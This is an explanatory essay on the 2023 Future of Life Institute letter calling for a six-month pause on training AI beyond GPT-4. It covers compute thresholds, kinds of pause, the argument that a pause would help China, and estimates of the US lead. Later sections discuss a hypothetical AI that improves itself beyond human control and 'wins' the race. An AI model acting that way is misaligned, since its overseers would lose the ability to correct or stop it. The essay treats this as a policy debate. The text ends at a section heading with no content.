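# The 2023 AI pause proposal: its effect on American companies and whether a pause can be enforced across countries

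## What the 2023 letter asked for

In *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. FLI is a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology. No leading laboratory paused, but the proposal started a long argument about how a pause would affect American companies if developers in other countries, especially China, continued, and whether anyone could make several countries stop at once.

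OpenAI, a San Francisco company, had released GPT-4 about a week before the letter. GPT-4 is a large language model. OpenAI first trained it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, then adjusted it with human feedback. Training is the long, expensive stage in which computers set a model's internal numbers. The "giant experiments" in the letter's title are training runs so large that, in FLI's view, even the people running them could not predict what the finished system would be able to do.

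Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the letter in consultation with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter. Bengio and Russell signed, as did Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. By September the letter had more than 30,000 signatures. The institute's list of prominent signatories included the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture, and a few research scientists at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. It included no executives of OpenAI, Microsoft, Google or Anthropic, whose consent a pause would have needed first.

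### The request

FLI asked the laboratories to pause "immediately". It said the pause should be "public and verifiable" and "include all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, it said, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium".

Laboratories and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, overseen by independent auditors, that would make any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Meanwhile, governments would set up AI regulators, track large concentrations of computing power, make developers liable for harm and fund safety research. In support of its case, FLI cited OpenAI's recent statement that the most advanced projects might at some point need to accept independent review before training and limit how fast their computing grew. FLI agreed and argued that this point had already come.

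The letter asked for a pause of at least six months, but the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was not consistent about what would end it. FLI's FAQ described a six-month halt. In *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a brief for legislators published on 12 April, the halt lasts until laboratories have protocols that meet the reasonable-doubt standard. FLI also conceded there that governments might not carry out all its recommendations within six months. Nobody had such protocols in 2023, so a pause on that condition could have run for years. Any estimate of the cost to American companies therefore depends on whether the pause is a fixed six-month delay or a halt with no end date.

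### What it covered, and how to measure it

Most AI work fell outside the request. The Future of Life Institute said in the FAQ that it was not seeking to ban AI research in general or withdraw products already on the market, and that the pause would affect only "a very small pool of actors". Companies could keep selling GPT-4, building applications on it and making it more accurate or reliable. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and the institute's president, later complained that the press had missed this. *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark* (Tegmark, 2023), submitted to a US Senate forum that October, quoted the letter's disclaimer that the pause meant only "stepping back from the dangerous race" to ever-larger systems.

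It was harder to say which systems counted as "more powerful than GPT-4". Kahn (2023) pointed out in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, a Fortune article published the day the story broke, that the letter contained no definition. In its FAQ, FLI used training compute as the measure. This is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually expressed in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Multiplying the number of chips by the operations each usefully performs per second and by the length of the run in seconds gives an estimate. In a hypothetical run, 10,000 chips that each manage 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) perform about 8.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A regulator could set a threshold in these units and forbid any run above it.

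Compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, but models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. Developers also have to know roughly how much compute a training run will use before they start, whereas nobody can test the abilities of a model that does not yet exist. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) argued in its brief that governments can monitor computing power more easily than talent, data or algorithms, since training a leading model took thousands of specialised chips over several months and those chips came through a highly centralised supply chain. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the organisation's scientific advisers, similarly argues that large computing clusters are easy to detect and that governments can withhold chips, which they cannot do with ideas. It also estimates that training compute has doubled roughly every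 six months over the past decade. On that trend, the shortest pause FLI proposed would have skipped about one doubling.

A threshold at GPT-4's level would have been hard to apply from the start because OpenAI had kept the model's training compute secret. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI declined to give the model's size, hardware or training compute, citing competition and safety. FLI had to use an estimate by Ben Cottier of the research group Epoch, which put GPT-4's training compute about 700 per cent above that of the next largest model. That estimate was good enough for a policy brief, but a company deciding whether its next run was lawful would have needed an official number, either disclosed by OpenAI or chosen by a regulator.

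A fixed limit would also have become less effective over time. FLI's own brief predicted that better chips and algorithms would reduce the resources that training requires, so a limit that held models at GPT-4's level in 2023 would have let through stronger ones later. In *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, Albergotti (2023) asked Tegmark whether the trend towards smaller and more efficient models was encouraging, and Tegmark replied that it made everything "even more scary". This might not have mattered much during a six-month pause, but an open-ended pause would have forced the regulator to keep lowering the limit.

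People in the field call models above or near such a line "frontier models", meaning those at or close to the highest level of general capability at the time. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) noted that OpenAI, Meta and regulators typically applied the term to the largest and potentially riskiest models. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, used a stricter definition, under which a frontier model must also differ from existing ones in scale, design or mix of abilities. Under either definition, the frontier moves as models improve, while FLI's line stayed at GPT-4. A developer well behind OpenAI, American or foreign, could therefore have complied fully with the letter and still trained models up to GPT-4's level while OpenAI paused.

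### Three different pauses

David Manheim, who took part in an online debate on the subject that September, complained in *What's in a Pause?* (2023) that there was little point in agreeing or disagreeing with a moratorium without first knowing what it would include and how it would work. The complaint applies to much of the argument over the letter, in which people used "pause" for at least three arrangements with different members and means of enforcement.

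In a voluntary pause, companies choose to stop, and any of them can restart when it likes. FLI put this version first. It believed that the laboratories "would like a pause" but felt competitive pressure to go on, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. However, each company has to trust the others, and American competition law may make it hard for rivals to agree to hold back together. Alaga and Schuett considered organising such a pause through public pressure, a formal agreement among developers, a shared outside auditor or a legal duty, and they named antitrust law as a particular obstacle. Their scheme also tied the pause to test results rather than a calendar date. Developers would stop when tests showed that a model had dangerous abilities, such as helping to design a biological weapon.

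If US law required a pause, American companies would not need to trust each other to keep it, since all of them would face the same penalty for breaking it. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who opposed the letter, wrote on Twitter that there was no realistic way to carry out the pause without governments, and that government action would be "awful innovation policy". But a US law would mainly bind companies under US jurisdiction. If developers elsewhere continued, only the US would pause, as people who worry about losing ground to China fear.

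A joint pause would bind the United States, China and any other country with developers near the frontier at the same time. It answers the worry about losing ground, provided that each government restrains its own companies and can verify that the others are doing the same. The second condition is harder to meet because it requires an agreement, a way to check compliance and a response to cheating, and six months is a short time to set up any of these.

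The letter's wording is compatible with all three. "All AI labs" and "all key actors" suggest that FLI wanted everyone included, and the letter refers to "governments" in the plural. But the body of the letter names no country and proposes no treaty, inspection body or penalty that would let one government hold another country's labs to a pause. FLI wanted the pause to be verifiable but, as Kahn also observed, did not explain how anyone would verify it. The letter's only connection to China is the signature of Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who had led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles. FLI's FAQ gave one short answer about foreign competition, saying that nobody wins by building an uncontrollable system and that six months was too short for others to catch up.

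FLI later supplied some of what the letter left out. In its April brief, it recommended national AI agencies, whose efforts an international body would "eventually" coordinate. Tegmark described the same order to Albergotti, saying that each government should first gain the ability to stop its own companies from doing anything reckless, and that governments should then talk to one another, much as Washington and Moscow had done over nuclear war. In that order, the first country to act would have paused alone until the talks succeeded or other governments acted on their own. FLI did not ask for a US-only pause, but its sequence could easily have begun with one.

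Export controls, which require government permission to send listed goods, software or technology abroad, already applied across borders. In October 2022 the US Department of Commerce had introduced licences for the export of many advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The Future of Life Institute found gaps in these rules in its brief. Licences applied only to certain destinations, and companies there had got round the restrictions by renting computing power from cloud providers. Even without these gaps, export controls would only limit what a foreign developer can buy. Unlike a pause, they would not oblige the developer to stop training with the chips it already has. They would also give nobody the right to inspect its data centres.

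### The outcome

OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when the first reports appeared. A spokesperson for Anthropic told Fortune it was helpful that people were beginning to debate approaches to safety, but did not commit the company to anything. Some critics rejected the letter's premise. The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan both argued that the letter fed the hype about AI and drew attention away from harms that existing systems were already causing.

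The six months ended on 22 September 2023 without any leading laboratory having announced a pause. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) newsletter *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later* conceded that a pause "never materialized" and that the race between companies had, if anything, intensified. Google was preparing to release its next model, Gemini, that autumn. The Senate had held hearings, the White House had obtained voluntary safety commitments from technology companies, and an international summit was planned in Britain, but none of this limited training runs. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, said in FLI's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), "No new laws have passed." Six months later, Aguirre (2024), FLI's executive director, pointed in *The Pause Letter* to an American executive order and the European Parliament's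 vote for the EU AI Act, but wrote that the companies had sped up.

Tegmark told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted to make it respectable to discuss one. He blamed competition for the companies' refusal. The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter" still thinks a pause is needed* reported that September that he saw developers as caught in "a race to the bottom". This fits what FLI had written in March about laboratories that would stop if their rivals did. But that is the campaigners' reading of the companies' motives. A simpler explanation is that some developers may have thought, as Ng did, that the benefits of continuing outweighed the risks, and would have declined even if every competitor had agreed to pause. The events of 2023 don't show which explanation is right, because nobody offered the laboratories a pause that all their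 rivals had already accepted. Only the voluntary version of the proposal was tested, since no government took up FLI's request to impose a moratorium if the companies would not act.

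## The view that a pause would have handed ground to foreign developers

On the day news of the letter broke, Mike Rounds, the South Dakota Republican who led the Senate's AI caucus, objected that a moratorium might stop only Americans. He warned in Fox News' *Musk’s push to halt AI development makes no sense* that it could put the United States at a "six months to a year disadvantage", and said he would need evidence that the Chinese Communist Party was going to stop too. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, agreed that adversaries would carry on. Senators Michael Bennet and JD Vance were more sympathetic to the signatories' call for caution. The Republican House Speaker, Mike Johnson, made the same argument as Rounds in September 2026, saying that the country could not impose a moratorium without losing its edge to China, according to Qi (2026) in *US AI ‘slow down vs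 no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, published by the Chinese newspaper Global Times.

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, opposed the pause about a week after Rounds did, "because it will simply benefit China". As reported by Prakash (2023), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*, he said that people might be understating the risks of AI, and he feared "a race to the bottom" in which companies released products they did not understand. But he expected any government response to be clumsy and wanted the industry to agree on its own guardrails. Those guardrails would bind only the companies that accepted them, so they could also benefit China, though less than a pause would.

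The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, took the same side. Richards (2023), then one of its policy directors, wrote that it was "safe to assume" that undemocratic countries would use a pause to gain a strategic advantage. He cited China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and the recent release of ERNIE Bot, a chatbot from the Chinese search company Baidu. These are evidence of ambition, but they don't show how the Chinese government would have responded to a proposal for a joint pause.

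Three members of an AI commission that the Chamber had assembled, Brent Orrell, Adam Thierer and Chris Meserole, wrote in the R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause* that the Soviet Union had ignored a treaty against biological weapons and raced to develop them. That example counts against a joint pause as well as a US-only one, since it concerns a government that broke an agreement. They also worried about delays to medical and energy research, although the pause proposed in the letter would have let most AI research continue.

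### The April 2023 hearing

At a hearing of a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity on 19 April, Rounds asked three expert witnesses whether other countries would even consider stopping, and what would happen if the United States slowed down while they continued (Senate Armed Services Committee, *The State of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications*, 2023).

Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, thought a verifiable international pause would be "close to impossible" to negotiate. He also doubted that the United States would know how to use the time. He preferred to delay China's access to advanced chips through the export controls of October 2022, while democracies kept their lead and set the standards.

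Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, asked what would be different "five months and 29 days" into a pause, apart from the advantage that America had given up. He was more concerned about China, which he said had already announced that generative models must display socialist characteristics and must not enable the overthrow of the state. He thought it would be "highly problematic" if AI built under those constraints became the global standard. Josh Lospinoso, who ran the defence technology company Shift5, said a pause would make the United States fall behind in military and cybersecurity applications and lose its influence over ethics and norms.

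The witnesses' answers make a stronger case together than separately. If nobody can verify a joint pause, the choice is between a US-only pause and no pause, and a US-only pause gives rivals time to gain ground. However, none of the witnesses gave Rounds any evidence about what Chinese companies or officials would do. All three also supported some regulation, and Matheny wanted licences for powerful models and compulsory reporting of large training runs.

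But Matheny later said that the "strongest argument for a pause" was that American laboratories needed to improve their cybersecurity so that adversaries could not steal their models. Asked what kept him up at night, he described new cyber and biological weapons, most likely made with models stolen from the United States or built with American technology. If the laboratories' models are easy to steal, some of the gains from continuing development go to the rivals they are trying to stay ahead of.

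### From a pause to a loss

The objection has four steps:

1. American companies stop.
2. Foreign companies carry on.
3. The American lead shrinks.
4. A smaller lead harms American security, commerce or influence over the rules for AI.

The first three are predictions, which evidence can support or undermine. The last combines a prediction about how much a few months' lead matters with a judgement about who ought to have it. Someone who accepts all four still has to decide whether the harm outweighs whatever safety the pause would provide. Rounds made that judgement at the hearing, calling it "the greater risk" to pause while competitors leapt ahead.

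Whether American companies would have stopped depends on the kind of pause. Prakash noted that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company, had said he would not comply. A voluntary pause that no company joined would not have handed ground to foreign developers, so the objection is much stronger against a moratorium enforced by US law.

Foreign companies could have gained ground while complying with the pause. Baidu lost $3 billion in market value when its ERNIE Bot disappointed investors at launch. A developer in Baidu's position, with models behind GPT-4, could have kept improving them up to that level, which was the letter's limit. Critics of a US-only pause therefore need to assume only that Chinese companies would have kept working, not that the Chinese government would have acted in bad faith.

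The blogger Scott Alexander replied directly to the claim that China would never agree. In *Pause For Thought*, his October 2023 post about the previous month's online debate on pausing, he suggested that the United States could start negotiating a treaty and sign only if enough other countries did. If China refused, the talks would end and America would have lost none of its lead. Alexander later complained, in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, that opponents kept attacking a unilateral pause that almost nobody wanted. That may be true of the campaigners he quoted, who asked for an international agreement, but the complaint is less fair to Rounds, who was answering a letter whose signatories asked laboratories to stop "immediately" and did not make this conditional on China.

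The size of the loss is harder to predict than the critics implied. If American companies are 18 months ahead and make no progress for six months while a rival keeps its pace, their lead falls to 12 months. If they are only six months ahead, it disappears. This subtraction gives Rounds's lower figure, but he did not explain the higher one, or say whether America would lose that much of its lead or end up that far behind. In replying that six months was too short for others to catch up, FLI did not deny that the lead would shrink.

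Subtracting the length of the pause from America's lead may also overstate the damage. Alexander reported that most people expected companies to need more than six months of preparation before their next big training run. If so, a short pause would have achieved little but also done little harm. A rival that learns by copying the leader may also slow down when the leader does. American companies would have kept their chips, and Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from late 2025, put America's total computing power at about ten times China's. He also warned of a "compute overhang", meaning that hardware would keep improving during a pause and companies would then use it to jump ahead all at once. He considered this dangerous because small steps give developers more chance to find and fix faults. The same jump, however, would have helped American companies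 recover some of the ground they had lost.

The American lead over China shrank even without a pause, by Schmidt's own account. China Daily's *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026) reports that he said in October 2026 that the gap had narrowed to about six months, from one or two years not long before. A pause in 2023 might have narrowed it sooner.

### What a smaller lead would cost

Rounds told the hearing that AI would be "the determining factor" in all future competition between great powers. If he was right, even a few months' delay could matter a great deal. Alexander disputed this in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. He argued that nobody remembers who "won" electricity, cars or computers, because every developed country soon had them and the balance of power hardly changed. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. He thought AI was closer to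 the stealth bomber, where a country that is behind has a somewhat worse version.

He allowed one exception, in which an AI could improve itself so quickly that the first country to build it would leave every rival behind almost overnight. But he argued that nobody would then have time to correct the system's mistakes, so the most urgent task would be alignment, which means making an AI pursue the goals people intend. He concluded that critics could not consistently dismiss the danger because AI was an ordinary technology and also refuse any delay because the race was decisive.

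This is a good answer to anyone who holds both views, but Schmidt took the dangers seriously and did not hold both. It also leaves out the cases in between. Alexander himself conceded that a modest lead might decide a badly timed war. AI could also speed up AI research substantially without an overnight leap. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary safety framework from the AI company Anthropic, plans for models that could compress two years of past progress into one. A country that reached that point six months before others might extend its lead considerably in that time.

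The argument about influence over rules depends most plainly on a value judgement. Sankar and Richards both wanted systems that reflected democratic values. Richards quoted Schmidt telling Congress that the alternative was technology "imbued with Chinese values, not American values". A reader who does not share that preference could accept every prediction about the race and still not mind the outcome. Sankar's warning also depends on the prediction that the country with the most advanced models sets the standard. Schmidt's more recent remarks give some reason to doubt that prediction. China Daily reported that he expected most countries to use Chinese models and credited China with advantages in cost and speed of deployment. American companies could still have competed on both under the 2023 letter's proposal.

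### Penalising the companies that comply

The companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey a request to pause, Alexander wrote in *Pause For Thought*. Unless someone can restrain the others, a pause "just hurts the companies that care about safety the most". Those companies lose customers and influence, and less careful ones decide what the next generation of models looks like. This problem would arise even if every developer were American.

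Anthropic has since adopted much the same reasoning. An earlier version of its policy committed it to keeping the risks from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the change in February 2026 as dropping a pledge to pause. In the new version, Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic had a commercial interest in reaching this conclusion, and it acknowledged that the situation had not yet arisen. Still, the change shows how hard it is for one company to keep a promise to stop when its competitors have not made one.

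A legal moratorium, FLI's fallback, would remove this penalty within the United States. Anthropic itself wrote that it would probably be best for outside bodies to oversee all the relevant developers and for countries to harmonise their rules. So the argument is mainly against relying on companies to pause voluntarily. Extending the argument to foreign companies brings back Rounds's objection.

Alexander also described a plan, which participants in the debate called a "surgical pause", under which a careful leader might reasonably stop alone. A developer that is well ahead can use some of its lead for safety work just before AI becomes dangerous. If the West were on the verge of building dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the West could pause for slightly less than two years and still finish first. Rounds and Schmidt, by contrast, spoke only of protecting a lead. Alexander acknowledged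 that nobody may know how large the lead is or when AI is about to become dangerous. The plan also gave little support to a pause in 2023, because researchers could expect to learn more from later, stronger models.

### Moving the research elsewhere

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who took part in the same debate, thought that a pause in some countries would change where the research happened and who did it. *Pause For Thought* quotes her prediction that developers in the pausing countries would set up illegal laboratories and train their models on hardware abroad. She also predicted that the researchers least concerned about safety would join companies in countries that had not paused, perhaps without leaving home, and that the governments of those countries would offer investment to attract them. As foreign models improved, voters and companies would press for an end to the pause, so progress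 abroad would in effect determine how long it lasted.

On this account, a pause could make the world less safe because the work would continue among less careful people, where regulators could not see them. That concern applies even if one does not care whether America leads. Belrose also thought researchers needed advanced models to make progress on alignment. Alexander replied that the few alignment researchers he had asked still had plenty of work to do with GPT-4.

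The most direct reply to Belrose's prediction about relocation is that researchers can move more easily than their computers. The participants who thought a pause could work wanted governments to monitor advanced chips at home and refuse to export them to countries that stayed outside, so a researcher who left would have fewer chips to work with. Her prediction about remote training is harder to answer, because these controls would not stop someone in a pausing country from renting an existing data centre abroad.

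Many of her predictions would also take years to come true. She expected enforcement to become harder as hardware grew cheaper and smaller, and she expected a political fight over when to lift the pause. Neither problem would have had much time to develop in six months, so these predictions are stronger objections to an indefinite pause than to a six-month one.

Belrose doubted that a treaty could solve the problem, and believed that an effective one would require some degree of global tyranny. David Manheim replied that treaties often do some good even when they don't fully succeed. He said that international cooperation had kept some countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, and that governments had successfully banned the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Another participant, Gerald Monroe, noted that many countries had built nuclear weapons anyway, and Manheim later conceded that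 a full moratorium would be harder to achieve than he had argued.

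## The view that a six-month pause was affordable

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) answered the objection about foreign competition by saying that nobody "wins" by building an uncontrollable system and that six months is "not long enough" for others to catch up. Max Tegmark repeated both points a month after the letter in a TIME essay, *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark, 2023). He wrote that the loudest objection he heard was "But China!" He doubted that six months would change who came out ahead, and he thought the contest was probably "a suicide race" that only the AI could win.

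The two points can persuade different people. Someone who considers AI fairly safe can still believe that America was far enough ahead to pause for six months, and someone who thinks China had already caught up can still believe that a country gains nothing by building an uncontrollable system first. The points also justify pauses of different lengths. A country that wants to stay ahead has to keep any pause shorter than its lead, but the danger of losing control would justify pausing until someone knows how to prevent it.

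### The size of the American lead

FLI gave no evidence in the FAQ that six months was too short. The best evidence came that June from *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, a Foreign Affairs article by Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding (2023). It addressed a separate question, whether regulating AI would hand leadership to China, and argued that it would not. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had warned the Senate of that danger in May. Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, was on OpenAI's board at the time.

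Chinese AI researchers said that their country's language models were at least two or three years behind the best American ones. By that estimate, American companies would still have been at least 18 months ahead after a six-month pause.

Toner, Xiao and Ding also expected Chinese progress to slow if innovation slowed elsewhere, because Chinese laboratories depended heavily on reproducing and adapting research published abroad. They compared these laboratories to a slower cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream. But a developer two years behind still has two years of American work to copy, so a six-month gap in new research might not have affected it until after the Americans had resumed. China's reliance on foreign research therefore protects the American lead less during a short pause than the comparison suggests.

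Chinese developers also depended on American chips. The three found 17 Chinese models trained on Nvidia chips and only three built with Chinese ones. Some developers did not have enough computing power of any kind. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023), which covers 26 models released between 2020 and 2022, reports that Huawei stopped training its PanGu model early and that Alibaba cut a planned 120-day run to 35 days. The largest training run it gives a figure for, by the server maker Inspur, used about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, roughly 50 times as much.

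Individual Chinese models had also disappointed. In 2021, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence advertised WuDao 2.0 as having ten times as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) as OpenAI's GPT-3, but WuDao 2.0 was a collection of models, which inflated the count. Baidu showed only prerecorded examples when it launched ERNIE Bot. Toner, Xiao and Ding added that Chinese developers faced censorship and stricter AI rules than their American competitors. In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China* (2023), however, Ding expected Beijing to soften the latest draft of these rules.

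The three were not defending a pause. They wanted Congress to pass AI legislation, and mentioned outside auditors, transparency requirements and liability. They doubted that such rules would slow American companies much, if at all, whereas a ban on larger training runs would slow them by design. A supporter of the pause can therefore use their evidence about the lead, but not their view that restrictions might do little to slow companies. Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?*, a newsletter essay from the same year, came closer to FLI's position. It argued that America was far enough ahead to set up guardrails "even if it stifles innovation", but the guardrails it discussed were also mostly audits and reporting requirements.

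### How reliable the estimates were

The estimate of two or three years was at the high end of what these researchers said in 2023. In an interview published the same month as the Foreign Affairs article, Ding said that Chinese laboratories had taken one and a half to two years to match GPT-3. In April, Ding and Xiao had called the best Chinese models "not far behind" Western ones, partly because Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 had set a record on an English-language test.

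These statements conflict less than they appear to. The 26 models all came out before GPT-4, and Ding had found no sign that they were trained with human feedback, the method OpenAI had used to turn GPT-3 into ChatGPT. Chinese companies could have been close to matching an American model from 2020 and still have been far behind GPT-4. All the numerical estimates were also well above six months.

Later measurements are less favourable to this view. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by more than 14. If the lead in March 2023 was close to that average, a six-month pause could have used up nearly all of it. Epoch AI's index is based on test results, so it is not directly comparable with Chinese researchers' impressions.

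Toner's view of the gap changed. In Clearer Thinking's *AI, US-China relations, and lessons from the OpenAI board* (2025), a podcast interview, she described China as "right behind us". The Chinese company DeepSeek had nearly replicated OpenAI's new reasoning models, which work through problems step by step, within a few months. But she compared the competition to people hiking through a snowy forest, where the leader has to find the path and those behind walk more easily in the trodden snow. She rejected the comparison to a race between two cars, in which the second pulls ahead as soon as the first hesitates.

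This is a weaker defence of the pause than the one available in 2023. FLI had said that others would not catch up in six months. Toner's comparison supports only the claim that they would not quickly overtake, because a follower that reaches the end of the trodden snow has caught up, even if it then has to slow down.

### Whether the pause would have ended on time

Even with a two-year lead, American companies would have stayed ahead only if the pause ended before the lead ran out, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had asked for "at least" six months. In its FAQ, FLI conceded that the coordination it hoped for would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It may have meant that this work could continue after training resumed. But if companies had to wait for the safety protocols, America's lead needed to be longer than the time the protocols took, which could have been more than six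 months.

The signatories' assessments that September suggest six months would not have been enough. In statements that the Future of Life Institute collected, Gary Marcus said that nobody had found a way to stop language models making things up or to guarantee that they would behave ethically. Anthony Aguirre said that the "steering wheel and brakes" needed to control AI development did not yet exist. No laboratory had paused, so these remarks do not show what the companies could have achieved by working together on safety for six months. But people who held these views would have had good reason to ask for an extension.

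FLI did have a precedent for a pause that ended. Scientists had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA because of possible hazards, and at the Asilomar conference in 1975 they agreed on rules under which the research could proceed safely. FLI credited the conference with helping biotechnology to advance. The example shows that researchers can stop and resume work on agreed terms. It is weaker evidence about competition, because FLI did not discuss whether anyone had continued the experiments during the pause and gained an advantage.

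A law with a fixed expiry date would have kept the pause short whatever the signatories wanted, but it would also have let companies resume without the protocols that were supposed to make the pause worthwhile. In 2023, FLI could promise a pause that was short enough to afford or one that lasted until safety standards were ready, but not both.

### A race that nobody wins

The claim that nobody wins does not depend on timing. Tegmark worried about an AI that could take over AI research and improve itself, the case that Scott Alexander treated as an exception. Researchers had no trustworthy plan for making such a system pursue goals compatible with human survival, so whoever built it first would lose control of it, and everyone would suffer the consequences. Tegmark could not see why Americans should fear losing control to "Chinese minds" more than to machines that did not care about people.

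He said that half of the AI researchers in a survey gave AI at least a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction. Katja Grace, a researcher who had run that survey of more than 550 experts, wrote more carefully in the TIME article *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023) that nearly half of them saw at least a 10 per cent chance of "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" effects if anyone built high-level machine intelligence. The respondents were judging a much more advanced technology than the next model after GPT-4.

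Grace also argued that the comparison with an arms race was wrong. In an ordinary arms race, both sides waste money on weapons, but either could win, and a side that stops will lose. With AI, the winner may be the AI itself, so a country can lose by rushing even if it cares only about its own interests. Whether rushing is a mistake depends on how much safety a slower pace adds, how bad it is to come second and how others respond. She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person sprints because somebody else might.

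Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, replaced the ice with rival cities, each hurrying to pull a wooden horse through its gates before its enemies can get one. The other cities' hurry doesn't show that a city is wise to want a horse. Politicians who talk of a race with China tend not to distinguish in this way between what people are doing and what is in their interest.

However, this reasoning supports a joint pause much better than a US-only pause, because an uncontrollable system built in one country could endanger everyone. A US-only pause would have delayed the first such system only if American developers were ahead of Chinese ones, and by at most the length of their lead. So anyone who uses the danger of losing control to defend a US-only pause also needs the claim about the size of the lead. Tegmark seems to have recognised this difficulty, since he wrote in the same essay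 that "No player can pause alone."

### Losing by going too fast

Robert Wright, an American journalist, argued for slowing down on grounds that don't depend on machines escaping human control. In Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots*, written soon after China published its draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, he observed that "Because China" had become the standard reply to anyone who suggested a moratorium. He argued that China was also a reason to have one, because America would lose if it rushed ahead and fell into chaos while China stayed stable.

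Wright compared this with other ways America might lose. He considered a Chinese invasion extremely unlikely. He also doubted that China would try to strangle the American economy, which provides many Chinese people with a living. He found social breakdown more plausible. Political groups could deploy large numbers of convincing bots, people could use new AI "agents" that act with little supervision for hacking, and rapid automation could add unemployment to existing grievances. Slower change would give people more time to find remedies. Meanwhile, he argued, America was making itself "the canary in the AI coal mine", and China could watch what happened to it.

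The argument is useful because it accepts the critics' goal of staying ahead of China, although Wright did not believe that the two countries were destined for an epic clash. But the pause FLI proposed was poorly suited to the harms he described. The agents he worried about, such as AutoGPT, ran on models that OpenAI had already released, and the pause would have left those models on the market. His argument supports regulating how people use AI better than it supports halting the training of larger models.

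A serious accident could also end a country's lead. Aguirre recalled that the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 had "effectively shuttered the American nuclear energy industry", and predicted that a similar disaster would do the same to AI. Navigating AI Risks made the same argument, citing the damage the Fukushima accident did to Japan's nuclear industry. If they are right, American companies had a commercial interest in a pause that made such a disaster less likely, though the size of that interest depends on how dangerous the next models were going to be.

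### The models that followed

Companies built models well beyond the limit FLI had proposed. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, used about 17 times as much training compute as GPT-4. Neither Grok 3 nor GPT-4's other early successors caused the loss of control that Tegmark feared or the collapse of American society that Wright had imagined. A pause in 2023 turned out to be unnecessary to prevent a catastrophe from the next generation of models.

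Some sceptics had expected this. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, called fear of AI the latest in a series of panics that had all proved wrong. Its examples included a 1964 prediction of an age of famine and warnings in the early 1970s that the Earth could not support four billion people. These failures are a reason to distrust confident predictions of disaster, but a list of only false alarms cannot show how often such alarms are false.

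Aguirre gave the main reply in March 2024, a year after the letter. He argued that developers did not know what abilities or risks the next generation of models would have, only that they would be greater. He accused even the safety-minded companies of planning to experiment until their models became clearly dangerous and only then to consider stopping. He wrote that they should stop before that point.

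A simple calculation shows how much the safe releases count against him. If each new generation of models had a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of getting through five generations safely would be about 3 per cent, so after five safe generations that estimate looks far too high. If the risk were 10 per cent each time, the chance would be 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 59 per cent. Five safe generations are therefore only weak evidence against a 10 per cent risk, which most people would still consider intolerable.

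Even this calculation assumes that the risk is the same each time, but Tegmark was arguing about systems that could take over AI research. The first models after GPT-4 could not do that, so their safe release is weak evidence about models that can. By 2026 that possibility was less remote, and Anthropic's safety policy already included plans for AI that would greatly accelerate research. But Aguirre's reply does not specify at which generation to stop. A country that paused before each one, as his reasoning might suggest, would soon lose any lead it had.

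The timing was also a problem for those who wanted both safety and an American lead. If the estimates from 2023 were right, a pause then would have threatened that lead least, but the models it would have delayed proved comparatively harmless. By the time models were strong enough that there was more reason to pause, Chinese developers were closer behind.

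## The view that the United States should pause only if China does

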